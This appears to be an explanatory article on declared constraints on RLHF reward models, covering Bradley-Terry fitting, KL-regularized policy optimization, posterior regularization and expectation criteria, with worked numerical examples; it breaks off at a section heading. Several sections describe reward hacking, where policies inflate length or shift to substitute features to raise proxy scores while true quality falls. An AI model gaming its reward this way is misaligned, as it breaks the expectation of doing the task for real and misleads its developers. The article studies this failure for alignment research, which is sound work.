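# Declared constraints on learned reward models, and whether they survive policy optimization

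## What is a learned reward model, and what is a declared constraint on it?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers of language models train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which writes the responses. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for qualities such as helpfulness, but most people can tell which of two replies helps them more.

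The people who build such a system usually know things about good replies that the reward model fails to learn from the judgments. A simple one, which will serve as the running example, is that longer replies should not win merely for being longer. A designer can state this rule explicitly, as a declared constraint, and build it into the reward model. Whether the constraint still has any effect once a policy has trained against the scores depends on how both networks learn.

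### Fitting scores to comparisons

A reward model usually starts life as a language model, to which developers add a small output layer that yields a single score. The training data consist of prompts, each with one response that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. To connect scores with choices, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, gives it in this form, for a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂:

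P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to prefer either. If the first response scores one point higher, the judge prefers it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88% of the time. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over all pairs, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. A lower loss means that the model assigns a higher probability to the annotators' choices.

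Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the fit. This ambiguity is harmless. A more serious one is that the comparisons don't show why annotators preferred one response to another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions explain the same preference data. Collecting more comparisons of the same sort does not show which is right. Suppose annotators like thorough replies, and thorough replies tend to be long. A network that rewards thoroughness and one that rewards length will then fit the comparisons about equally well.

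### Training a policy on the scores

With the reward model fixed, developers train the policy to score highly on it. They also charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before this training. The usual objective is to maximize

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here R is the reward model's score, and the average is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and is zero when the two are identical. The KL weight β sets how heavily that movement is penalized, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

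The problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into something to minimize, and after a little rearrangement what remains is the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. A divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, which gives

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, the optimal policy takes each reply's old probability and multiplies it by an exponential of its reward.

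Because of that exponential, a small difference in reward can greatly change the optimal policy when β is small. Suppose the reward model gives a reply 0.1 extra points only for being longer. At β = 1, the bonus raises the odds of that reply over an equally good short one by about 11%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by 2.7, and at β = 0.02, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in a training experiment, by 148. These figures describe the optimum, and real training runs stop short of it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair the same way and still produce different policies.

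Two of the methods developers use to apply this pressure recur in the experiments. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the network's weights. By a standard formula, its divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) changes the weights. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with positive values more probable and the rest less probable, with the KL penalty included in the loss.

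### Reward hacking

The score is a proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls, though some authors use the term only when the true reward falls. The problem predates language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach because its designer noticed that clean offices use a lot of it. The robot may then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. In language models, the most common form of reward hacking is the inflation of surface features that correlate with high scores, such as wordiness, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

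The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking true quality through a training run would have taken an enormous number of human judgments, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. On 90,000 of these they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then they optimized against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they found that two simple curves fit the gold score:

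best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy model and on its data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and optimizing beyond that point makes the responses worse. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. More comparisons and larger proxies both helped. A heavier KL penalty did not help in their set-up. It acted like stopping the run early and gave no extra gold reward at a given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

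Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to the policy's responses moving outside the region that the reward model's training data covered, where the link between score and quality is weaker. They give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy score will keep rising with length, and optimization will push the policy past the point where more words help. In other experiments of the same kind, they had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the proxy were the true reward plus independent, well-behaved noise, some of the optimization would go into selecting lucky noise, but the true reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly.

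A gold model stands in for human judges but has none of their inconsistencies, so the exact curves may not carry over to people. The ceiling still appears in experiments from 2026, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the highest achievable gold reward grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Lambert goes further and calls over-optimization unavoidable wherever the reward is itself a learned model.

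### Four kinds of declared constraint

A declared constraint is a property of the reward, or of the responses, that a designer states explicitly instead of leaving the network to learn it from examples. It specifies what the training comparisons leave undetermined. Declared constraints come in four kinds.

The simplest kind of declared constraint is a rule that applies to every response. Lambert describes a common one, in which the reward model scores only replies that reach a proper end, and a reply cut off at the system's maximum length gets a penalty instead.

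An expectation constraint limits an average over many cases, so individual cases can exceed the limit. Aouad and colleagues write the KL penalty as a constraint of this kind, in which the policy's divergence from the reference policy, averaged over prompts, must not exceed a limit K. The policy can therefore diverge a lot on one prompt if it diverges very little on others.

A reward model is independent of a feature if its score does not change with that feature when everything else relevant is held fixed. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious when the true reward meets this condition. They also give a simple way to impose a linear version of the condition on a reward model. To correct for length, they find the linear combination of features, such as length and expressed confidence, that best predicts the score, then subtract length times its coefficient from the score. The corrected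 score has no linear reliance on length in the data used to fit the coefficient.

Finally, a designer can require an ordering, which specifies which of two responses must score higher and sometimes by how much. For the Llama 2 chat models, Meta's researchers added a margin m to the comparison loss, making it −log σ(r_c − r_r − m), where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The margin is larger when annotators rated the two responses further apart, so a clearly better response has to outscore the other by more.

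The sentence about length could take any of these forms, with quite different results. A cap on length catches only extreme cases. A limit on the average length of high-scoring replies would also count against replies that needed to be long. An ordering could require that, of two replies with the same content, the longer never score higher, but someone would have to produce such pairs. Independence is closest to the sentence's wording, but the word "merely" complicates it because length often carries some information about quality. The designer must therefore be able to measure whatever length legitimately stands for.

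Constraints can also be hard or soft. A hard constraint rules out every solution that violates it. A soft constraint allows violations but penalizes them, usually through a slack variable ξ that is zero or more. The designer replaces "at most 200 tokens on average" (a token is a word or part of one) with "at most 200 + ξ" and subtracts a multiple of ξ from the objective. There is no penalty within the limit, and beyond it the penalty grows with the overshoot. A flat penalty is cruder because it applies from the first token. In their training experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtract λ points per hundred tokens, where λ is the constraint's weight in the objective and is set to 4 or 8 in the penalized runs. At λ = 4, no length is forbidden, and a reply that is a hundred tokens longer still scores higher overall if the reward model gives it more than four extra points.

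A hard constraint can apply to an average rather than to each reply. For example, a hard limit of 200 tokens on average reply length allows a 2,000-token reply if enough short replies offset it.

### Which responses the constraint covers

Like an average, a statement that the score does not depend on length must be defined over a particular set of responses. One option is the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers check a reward model. The other is the policy-induced distribution, which consists of the responses that the optimized policy writes. Training makes the two differ, since its purpose is to change what the policy writes.

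A constraint on a reward model can hold on the replies used to audit it and fail on the replies a policy learns to write. Lamparth and colleagues note that their measure of reliance depends on the reward model, the list of features and the distribution, so the same reward model yields a different number on a different distribution. For example, suppose an audit set contains only replies of 50 to 300 tokens, and the score ignores length in that range but rises with every word above 300 tokens. The audit would correctly find no reliance on length in that set, but a policy trained to raise its score would still end up writing 600-token replies. Even where a correction for length holds, the optimization pressure may shift to another feature, which Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution.

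*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. It reports that adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

Amodei and colleagues already saw the same difficulty when they brought declared constraints into AI safety. They wanted scalable oversight, or ways to supervise a system when carefully judging each decision is impractical, and they proposed telling the learner something about its decisions in aggregate. Their example was generalized expectation criteria, a relative of posterior regularization, in which a user supplies statistics about a whole population, such as that sentences contain at least one noun on average. They hoped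 that researchers could extend the approach to agents, but added that feedback is more interactive with agents and "i.i.d. assumptions may be violated". Data are i.i.d., or independent and identically distributed, when each case is drawn separately from one unchanging source. A collection of newspaper sentences is close to that, and declaring a fact about its nouns doesn't change the sentences. But a policy's replies shift toward whatever the score rewards, so the average the designer declared may soon describe replies that the policy no longer writes.

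## How do posterior regularization and expectation constraints work?

Between 2007 and 2010, several natural-language processing groups developed methods for imposing declared averages, including the generalized expectation criteria that Amodei and colleagues hoped to extend to agents. The groups were training programs to tag, parse or segment text, and they had little hand-labelled text but plenty of unlabelled text. They often knew simple facts about the correct labels, such as that a citation has only one title, and their methods turn such facts into training signals. None of this work concerned reward models, but the mathematics carries over if each unlabelled case is a comparison between two replies and its label is the preferred reply.

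### Penalizing the gap

The most direct way to impose a declared average is to penalize a model whenever its average prediction misses the target. A generalized expectation criterion is such a penalty. *Generalized Expectation Criteria* (McCallum, Mann and Druck, 2007) gives the example of an expert who expects at least 70% of the documents containing the word "ice" to be about ice hockey rather than baseball. The expert doesn't have to label any documents or know what values the model's parameters should take.

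Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, train a classifier with parameters θ to maximize

log-likelihood of the labelled examples − λ · KL(g ‖ p̄_θ)

along with a standard penalty on large parameters. Here g is the declared distribution over labels, and p̄_θ is the model's predicted distribution averaged over all the unlabelled examples. The multiplier λ sets how much a missed target costs relative to a badly predicted label. Mann and McCallum set it to ten times the number of labelled examples and found that it needed little tuning.

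Training then adjusts the parameters in small steps. If the penalty is the squared gap between the average and its target, each parameter moves in proportion to the gap times the covariance between its feature and the constrained quantity, which measures how much the two vary together. A constraint on "ice" therefore also changes the weight of "puck", because some documents contain both words, and a higher weight on "puck" in those documents raises the share of "ice" documents that the model assigns to hockey. A few declared averages can train a model with thousands of features in this way.

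However, many different models can match the same target average. McCallum and colleagues found that many parameter settings could satisfy the criteria equally well in most of their experiments, so they relied on other terms in the objective to choose among them. Mann and McCallum describe a bad solution that training occasionally produces. With three classes and declared shares of 50%, 35% and 15%, the model may give exactly those probabilities to every example. Its average then matches the declared shares exactly, but it puts every example in the largest class. To prevent this in tasks with several classes, they sharpened the predictions before averaging, in effect raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling. A target for length can fail in the same way. A model that gives the longer reply a 0.6 chance in every comparison has an average of exactly 0.6, but it favours the longer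 reply every time.

### Projecting, refitting and repeating

Generalized expectation criteria act directly on the model's parameters, whereas posterior regularization first corrects the model's predictions on the unlabelled cases, then trains the model on the corrected predictions. *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (Ganchev, Graça and colleagues, 2010) sets out the method for models with hidden labels. The "posterior", p(y), is the model's distribution over complete sets of those labels, y, given the text.

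The designer chooses a feature φ, which assigns a number to any set of labels, and a limit b. The constraint is E_q[φ] ≤ b, where q is a candidate distribution over labels. In the running example of Ganchev and colleagues, a part-of-speech tagger should find at least one verb in every sentence. Because the method states every constraint as an upper limit, φ is minus the number of verbs and b is −1. The constraint applies only to the average number of verbs under q, so q can meet it and still give some probability to a tagging without verbs.

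The projection step finds the candidate closest to the model's own predictions:

minimize KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)), subject to E_q[φ] ≤ b

To solve this, attach a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the constraint, and another, γ, to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one:

Σ q(y) log(q(y) / p(y)) + λ (Σ q(y) φ(y) − b) + γ (Σ q(y) − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q(y) is zero, so log q(y) − log p(y) + 1 + λφ(y) + γ = 0. Rearranging gives

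q*(y) = p(y) · exp(−λφ(y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each labelling keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as φ grows. The optimal policy π* has the same form, with R/β in place of −λφ.

The right λ maximizes −λb − log Z(λ), whose slope is E_q[φ] − b, so an algorithm can start at zero and raise λ for as long as the average of φ under q exceeds the limit b. If the model's predictions already satisfy the constraint, λ stays at zero and the predictions don't change. Searching over λ involves far fewer variables than searching over q directly. A 20-word sentence with 17 possible tags per word has about 4 × 10²⁴ taggings, each with its own probability, but one constraint has one multiplier. This only helps if the averages under q are easy to compute. They are when φ is a sum over single words or neighbouring pairs, because q then has the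 same structure as the tagger and the same algorithms work on both.

The refit then treats the probabilities in q* as soft labels. A word that q* makes 70% likely to be a verb counts as 0.7 of a verb and 0.3 of something else. The refit chooses the parameters that make these labels, and any hand-made ones, most likely. The refitted model's predictions may violate the constraint again, so the procedure repeats from the projection. Without the constraint, the procedure is expectation-maximization, the standard algorithm for models with hidden labels.

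Ganchev and colleagues prove that no round lowers the overall objective, which is the log-likelihood of the data minus the divergence between the model's predictions and q*, the nearest distribution that satisfies the constraint. The procedure can still converge to a local optimum. The model itself is not guaranteed to satisfy the constraint. It comes close if its parameters are flexible enough to reproduce q*, but it may violate the constraint on new text.

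### Three comparisons

Suppose a reward model gives the longer reply a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 of winning three comparisons, an average of 0.77. The designer declares that the average may not exceed 0.6. Let φ be the number of comparisons that the longer reply wins, so b = 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If the comparisons are independent, the formula for q* applies to each one separately, and it multiplies the longer reply's odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) by exp(−λ). The expected number of wins falls to 1.8 when λ is about 0.87, which makes exp(−λ) about 0.417.

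| Comparison | Probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 9.00 | 3.75 | 0.79 |
| Second | 0.80 | 4.00 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| Third | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.77 | | | 0.60 |

The average now meets the limit, and no other set of probabilities meets it with a smaller divergence from the original ones. Subtracting 0.167 from each probability would also give an average of 0.6, but the total divergence would be 0.242 instead of 0.228.

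The individual comparisons look less satisfactory. The first still strongly favours the longer reply, while the third now favours the shorter one. The most lopsided prediction moved least, by 0.11, and the closest one moved most, by 0.22. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer replies led by 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41 points before the projection, which takes 0.87 points off each lead regardless of why the reply was ahead. If annotators preferred the longer reply in the third comparison because it was better, the projection has replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one. If the longer reply in the first comparison led only because of padding, it keeps most of its undeserved advantage.

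The designer could instead set a separate limit of 0.6 on each comparison, much as Ganchev and colleagues mostly set limits on single sentences. The multipliers would then be 1.79, 0.98 and zero, and all three probabilities would be 0.6. That removes the flip, but the longer reply is now favoured in every comparison, as in the degenerate solution above. Neither version includes information about how good the replies are, which is needed to decide which one should be favoured.

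### Slack

Declared limits sometimes contradict one another, so that no q satisfies them all, and even a good rule usually has exceptions. Slack deals with both problems by letting an average exceed its limit. The designer can cap the excess. In the running example, a cap of 0.05 lowers λ to 0.63, and the probabilities become 0.83, 0.68 and 0.44.

Alternatively, the designer can add a penalty to the divergence, equal to σ times the expected number of wins beyond the limit. Ganchev and colleagues show that the two versions lead to the same solutions, since every cap has a matching σ. The penalty makes σ an upper bound on λ. At σ = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.85, 0.71 and 0.48, and their average of 0.68 is still over the limit. Any σ above 0.87 meets the limit exactly. How large σ must be therefore depends on how far the model's own predictions are from meeting the limit.

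Slack can also improve accuracy. *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning* (Chang, Ratinov and Roth, 2007) tested it on Craigslist apartment advertisements. The task was to label each word with its field, such as rent, size or neighbourhood. The rule was that fields change only at punctuation marks or new lines, which most but not all advertisements follow. A model trained on 100 labelled advertisements got 76.3% of the words right. Applying the rule without exceptions raised this to 78.7%, and applying it as a penalty raised it to 80.6%.

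### Rougher and fuller relatives

Chang and colleagues propose constraint-driven learning, a rougher version of posterior regularization. For each unlabelled text, the method searches for the labellings with the highest model score after subtracting a penalty for violated constraints. It keeps the best K (up to 50 in the experiments), treats them as equally likely and retrains the model on them. Ganchev and colleagues show that this approximates posterior regularization with q restricted to putting all its weight on one labelling or spreading it evenly over K.

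This method allows a wider choice of constraints. A rule such as "each field appears at most once" involves the whole text, so the exact algorithms could not handle it, but a search can. However, the method discards uncertainty. In the length example, with K = 1 and no slack, only labellings with at most one win for the longer reply stay within the limit of 1.8. The most likely of these gives the longer reply the first comparison and the shorter reply the other two. The model would then train on probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, which would push it towards certainty on the comparison where it already favoured the longer reply most. Chang and colleagues also had to set the penalties by hand, whereas posterior regularization calculates λ from the limit.

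*Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2009) starts from a full Bayesian model that treats every piece of information about the hidden labels as a noisy measurement. A measurement can be a single label or a statement such as "the word 'bedroom' belongs to the size field at least 90% of the time". Bayes' rule combines these measurements with a prior over the parameters to give a distribution over both labels and parameters.

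Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for realistic problems, because one measurement may tie together every unlabelled example. Liang and colleagues therefore keep a distribution over the labels but only a single value for the parameters, which they call a potential weakness. They also penalize the error of the average labelling instead of averaging the errors of all labellings. After these two steps, their objective is the one that posterior regularization optimizes. Ganchev and colleagues arrange all four methods as successive approximations to the Bayesian account:

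| Method | Treatment of the declared average | Main cost | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from measurements | Weighs every labelling by its fit to the measured value | Infeasible exactly; in practice the same as posterior regularization | Labels and parameters in theory, labels alone in practice |
| Generalized expectation criteria | Compare the target with the model's average prediction | Covariances between the constrained quantity and every model feature | Labels, through the model's own probabilities |
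| Posterior regularization | Moves a separate distribution q until its average meets the limit | Repeated projections | Labels, through q |
| Constraint-driven learning | Searches for likely labellings with few violations | A search that can miss the best labelling | A choice among K labellings |

Computing the covariances is slow. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2012) proposes an algorithm equivalent to posterior regularization with penalized slack and compares it with generalized expectation criteria. For a sequence in which each word can take one of k labels, the algorithm takes time proportional to k². Generalized expectation criteria take time proportional to k³, or k⁴ if a constraint concerns neighbouring labels. With the 11 labels the paper uses for apartment advertisements, that is 11 or 121 times as much work.

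The two methods had similar accuracy in ten document-classification tests, with the projection algorithm significantly better in three and generalized expectation criteria in two. On the advertisements, with the same constraints and no labelled examples, generalized expectation criteria labelled 66.6% of the words correctly and the projection algorithm 61.2%, so the covariances evidently helped. But the projection algorithm needs less computation, which made it practical to add a constraint that 90% of neighbouring words share a field, and this raised its accuracy to 68.1%.

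### Results on citations, advertisements and parsing

Chang and colleagues also tested their method on citations, where the program had to mark the author, title, date and ten other fields. They wrote eleven constraints, for example that a citation starts with an author or an editor, and that "pp." and "pages" indicate page numbers. With 20 labelled citations, a model trained on the labels alone got 70.1% of the words right. Adding 1,000 unlabelled citations to the training raised this to 75.0%, and using the constraints in that training raised it to 79.4%. When the program also applied the constraints while labelling the test citations, accuracy reached 86.1%, as high as the plain model achieved with 300 labelled citations.

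The last of these gains, nearly seven points from enforcing the constraints again at test time, shows that the model had learned little of them during training. If it had learned them fully, enforcing them again would have changed almost nothing. The model was simple and couldn't represent many of the rules.

More flexible models absorb more of a constraint during training. Ganchev and colleagues trained models to match English words with their French translations in 100,000 sentence pairs from parliamentary proceedings. Without constraints, such models tend to match four or five words to a single rare one, so they required that each word have at most one partner on average. Although no parameter in the model expresses this rule, training with it cut the uncertainty in the model's translation table from between 2.0 and 2.6 bits per word to 0.6. Repeating the projection at test time still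 always improved the result.

It is less clear that a full distribution over labels works better than a short list. On the citation task, Bellare and colleagues report gains of 3 to 6 points over constraint-driven learning, for instance 74.6% against 71.0% with five labelled citations. But they compared against Chang and colleagues' results without constraints at test time. With those constraints, Chang and colleagues had reached 77.8%. Bellare and colleagues also used a stronger underlying model, which got 94.0% from 300 labelled citations without any constraints, while Chang and colleagues' constrained system got 88.2%. On the advertisements, Liang and colleagues' method did worse than constraint-driven learning with 10 labelled examples (71.4% against 74.7%) and slightly better with 100 (82.5% against 81.7%).

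Mann and McCallum declared only the share of words belonging to each field. With five labelled advertisements and 2,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 56.2% when they supplied the true shares, and to 51.9% when they estimated the shares from the five labelled ones. With 100 labelled examples, supplying the true shares raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on advertisements and lowered it slightly on citations. The declared shares did not have to be very accurate. In a test on recognizing names in news text, the most common class made up 84% of the cases, and declaring 61% instead lowered accuracy only slightly.

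To train parsers for languages without hand-parsed text, Ganchev and colleagues parsed the English half of a set of translated sentences and carried the links between words over to the Bulgarian or Spanish half. Many of these links are wrong, because translations are loose and word matching makes mistakes. The constraint therefore required only that parses keep at least 90% of the transferred links in each sentence on average, with each possible parse weighted by its probability under the model. The baseline built one complete parse per sentence from the transferred links, filled the gaps at random and trained on the result as if it were correct. With 10,000 training sentences, the constraint raised the share of words attached to the right parent from 63.8% to 66.9% in Bulgarian and from 67.6% to 70.6% in Spanish. With a second type of parser, the gains were 1.3 points in each language.

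### A corpus that does not respond

These gains came under favourable conditions. The citations, advertisements and translated sentences were fixed collections, so the i.i.d. assumption, which Amodei and colleagues doubted would hold for agents, was reasonable wherever the test and training examples came from the same source.

Exceptions did limited harm for the same reason. If one citation in a hundred broke a rule, the model might mislabel that citation, but the mistake did not make such citations more common, because nobody was searching for texts where the constraint failed.

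Policy training amounts to such a search. In the three-comparison example, the corrected model still gives the longer reply a 0.79 chance of winning the first comparison. If a policy learned to write mostly replies like that one, the average over its comparisons would rise from 0.6 towards 0.79, even with λ and the reward model unchanged.

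## Why does a constraint hold at one strength of optimization and fail at another?

A declared average can miss its target even when a policy finds no exceptions to exploit. The multiplier λ that brings the average to its target at one strength of optimization produces a different average at any other strength, because a constraint in posterior regularization and a reward in policy training occupy the same place in the same equation.

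### The constraint as a reward

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, set out this correspondence. They write the projection step with a constraint function f, which is higher for outputs that fit the designer's knowledge better, and a weight α that the designer chooses. The step minimizes

KL(q ‖ p) − α · E_q[f(x)]

where p is the model's own distribution over outputs x. The solution is q*(x) = p(x) · exp(α f(x)) / Z, the familiar exponential form. Several reinforcement learning methods penalize each new policy for moving away from the old one. They minimize the same expression, with the reward R in place of f and the old policy in place of p. The RLHF objective fits too, with the reference policy as p and α equal to 1/β.

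Hu and colleagues line up four fields in this way:

| | Posterior regularization | KL-regularized reinforcement learning | Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Generative adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Data or generated outputs | States and actions | Demonstrations | Data or generated outputs |
| p | Generative model | Old policy | Uniform distribution | Generator |
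| f or R | Constraint | Reward | Learned reward | Discriminator |
| q | Projected distribution | New policy | Policy | None |

The last column is a looser analogy than the others. A generative adversarial network trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated examples from real ones.

In the original method, Ganchev and colleagues calculate λ from a declared limit, and λ is zero once the predictions satisfy that limit. This version uses a fixed α with no limit attached, so the pressure never stops. If a model could copy q* perfectly at each refit, each projection would apply the factor exp(αf) again, giving a total factor of exp(3αf) after three rounds. In practice, the model's ordinary training objective pulls it back towards the data. Policy training also gives the reward a fixed weight, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

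### Learning the unknown part of a constraint

Hu and colleagues wanted the correspondence because designers can often state only part of a constraint. In their image task, a program received a photograph of a person and had to draw the same person in a new pose. The constraint was that each body part in the generated image should match the same part in the true image. Checking this requires a parser that labels every pixel as head, leg and so on. Nobody can write such a parser by hand, so the constraint function has parameters φ that have to be learned.

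The obvious approach is to adjust φ so that f is high on samples from q. But that fits the constraint to the model's own outputs, which may be poor, especially early in training. Hu and colleagues instead treat f as an unknown reward and the real examples as demonstrations of good behaviour. They choose φ to make the real examples likely under q, which gives the gradient

α · (average of ∇f over real examples − average of ∇f over samples from q)

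Each update raises the average of f on real examples and lowers its average on the constrained model's current output. The second average is estimated by drawing samples from p and weighting each one by exp(αf). Training alternates between updating the constraint and updating the model.

On the image task, annotators compared three models on 200 test cases. They ranked the model with the learned constraint best in 77% of cases, the one with a fixed constraint best in 12%, and the one without a constraint best in 3%. The models scored 0.727, 0.679 and 0.676 respectively on a standard measure of similarity to the true image, so the fixed constraint barely improved similarity. Its parser was trained on a separate dataset, and Hu and colleagues think it fitted the new images badly.

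The second task was to fill the gaps in sentences from film reviews. The constraint was a second network that scored how well the missing words could be recovered from the finished sentence. Learning the constraint as a reward lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 30.3 to 28.7. Learning it in the obvious way raised perplexity to 31.3. Annotators slightly preferred the model whose constraint was learned as a reward, choosing its outputs in 24% of cases and the unconstrained model's in 19%.

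Neither experiment tested strong optimization. The constraints also compared outputs with a known correct answer, which a reward model for open-ended replies does not have.

### Reward weights are multipliers

The learning rule comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed it in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model how taxi drivers choose routes. Each route has a list of feature counts f, such as miles of interstate and number of left turns. Its reward is θ·f, where θ holds one weight per feature.

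Their constraint is an expectation constraint. The average feature counts over the routes the model predicts must equal the averages over the drivers' actual routes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why matching averages is enough. If the drivers' true reward is linear in the features, any policy with the same averages earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are.

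However, many distributions over routes have the right averages, and many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every route optimal. Ziebart and colleagues therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which has no preferences beyond those that the averages require. It gives each route the probability

P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z(θ)

This is the solution of the projection step when p is uniform. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the weights θ are the Lagrange multipliers of the matching constraints. Training raises a feature's weight when the drivers' routes contain more of that feature than the model's routes do, and it stops when the averages match.

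Ziebart and colleagues applied this to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments with 22 features. On average, the most probable route under the model covered 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72% for the fastest route.

That test used the weights differently from training. With the trained weights, routes match the drivers' averages when their probabilities are proportional to exp(θ·f), which corresponds to β = 1. Always taking the most probable route corresponds to β close to zero, where nothing guarantees that the averages still match. If the drivers take the interstate on 70% of otherwise similar trips, the fitted model does too, but a planner that maximizes the same reward takes it every time.

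### One multiplier at several strengths

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses contain some feature, such as a worked example, and the designer wants 50%. The distribution closest to the reference policy that meets this target multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(λ). Raising the odds from 3 to 7 to even requires exp(λ) = 7/3, so λ = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

Now let the designer use this multiplier as a reward. A response with the feature earns 0.85 points and any other response earns nothing. At the optimum for KL weight β, the odds of the feature are

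(3/7) · exp(λ/β) = (3/7) · (7/3)^(1/β)

At β = 1, the feature appears in 50% of responses, as intended. Stronger optimization (lower β) raises the rate to 70% at β = 0.5 and 99.95% at β = 0.1, while weaker optimization lowers it to 40% at β = 2. The feature, the reference policy and the reward are the same in every case.

Scaling the reward with β would fix this example, since a bonus of 0.085 points gives 50% at β = 0.1. But a real reward model also scores other things. Suppose responses with the feature earn 0.2 points more for those. The bonus that produces 50% is then 0.85β − 0.2, which is a bonus of 0.65 points at β = 1 but a penalty of 0.115 points at β = 0.1. A multiplier fitted at β = 1 would therefore reward the feature at β = 0.1, where a penalty is needed.

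A limit on length behaves similarly. In the earlier example of three comparisons, the projection lowered the longer reply's average chance of winning to 0.6. Suppose a policy starts out equally likely to write either reply in each comparison, then trains on the corrected scores. At β = 1, it writes the longer reply 60% of the time on average. At β = 0.1, the odds in each comparison are raised to the tenth power, and the average becomes 67% because the policy almost always writes the longer reply in the first two comparisons and almost never in the third.

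A designer could adjust β instead of the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the relation between β and the share of valid responses when the reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one. If 30% of the reference policy's responses are valid, β = 1.18 gives 50% and β = 0.18 gives 99%. But the same β applies to every constraint, so it cannot be set separately for each. No positive β gives 100%, because the exponential factor never reduces a response's probability to zero.

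Lowering β to approach 100% validity can also reduce the variety of a policy's responses. In theory, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy with its invalid responses filtered out, which keeps the variety of the valid ones. A real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy is 93% valid and spreads its probability much as the filtered distribution does. Another is 98% valid but gives 88% of its probability to one output. When β is below about 0.064 in this example, the second policy scores better on the objective because it comes closer to satisfying the constraint, even though it has lost most of its variety.

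These percentages are again exact optima. Practical algorithms such as GRPO only approximate them, as Fan notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

### Aiming at the constrained distribution

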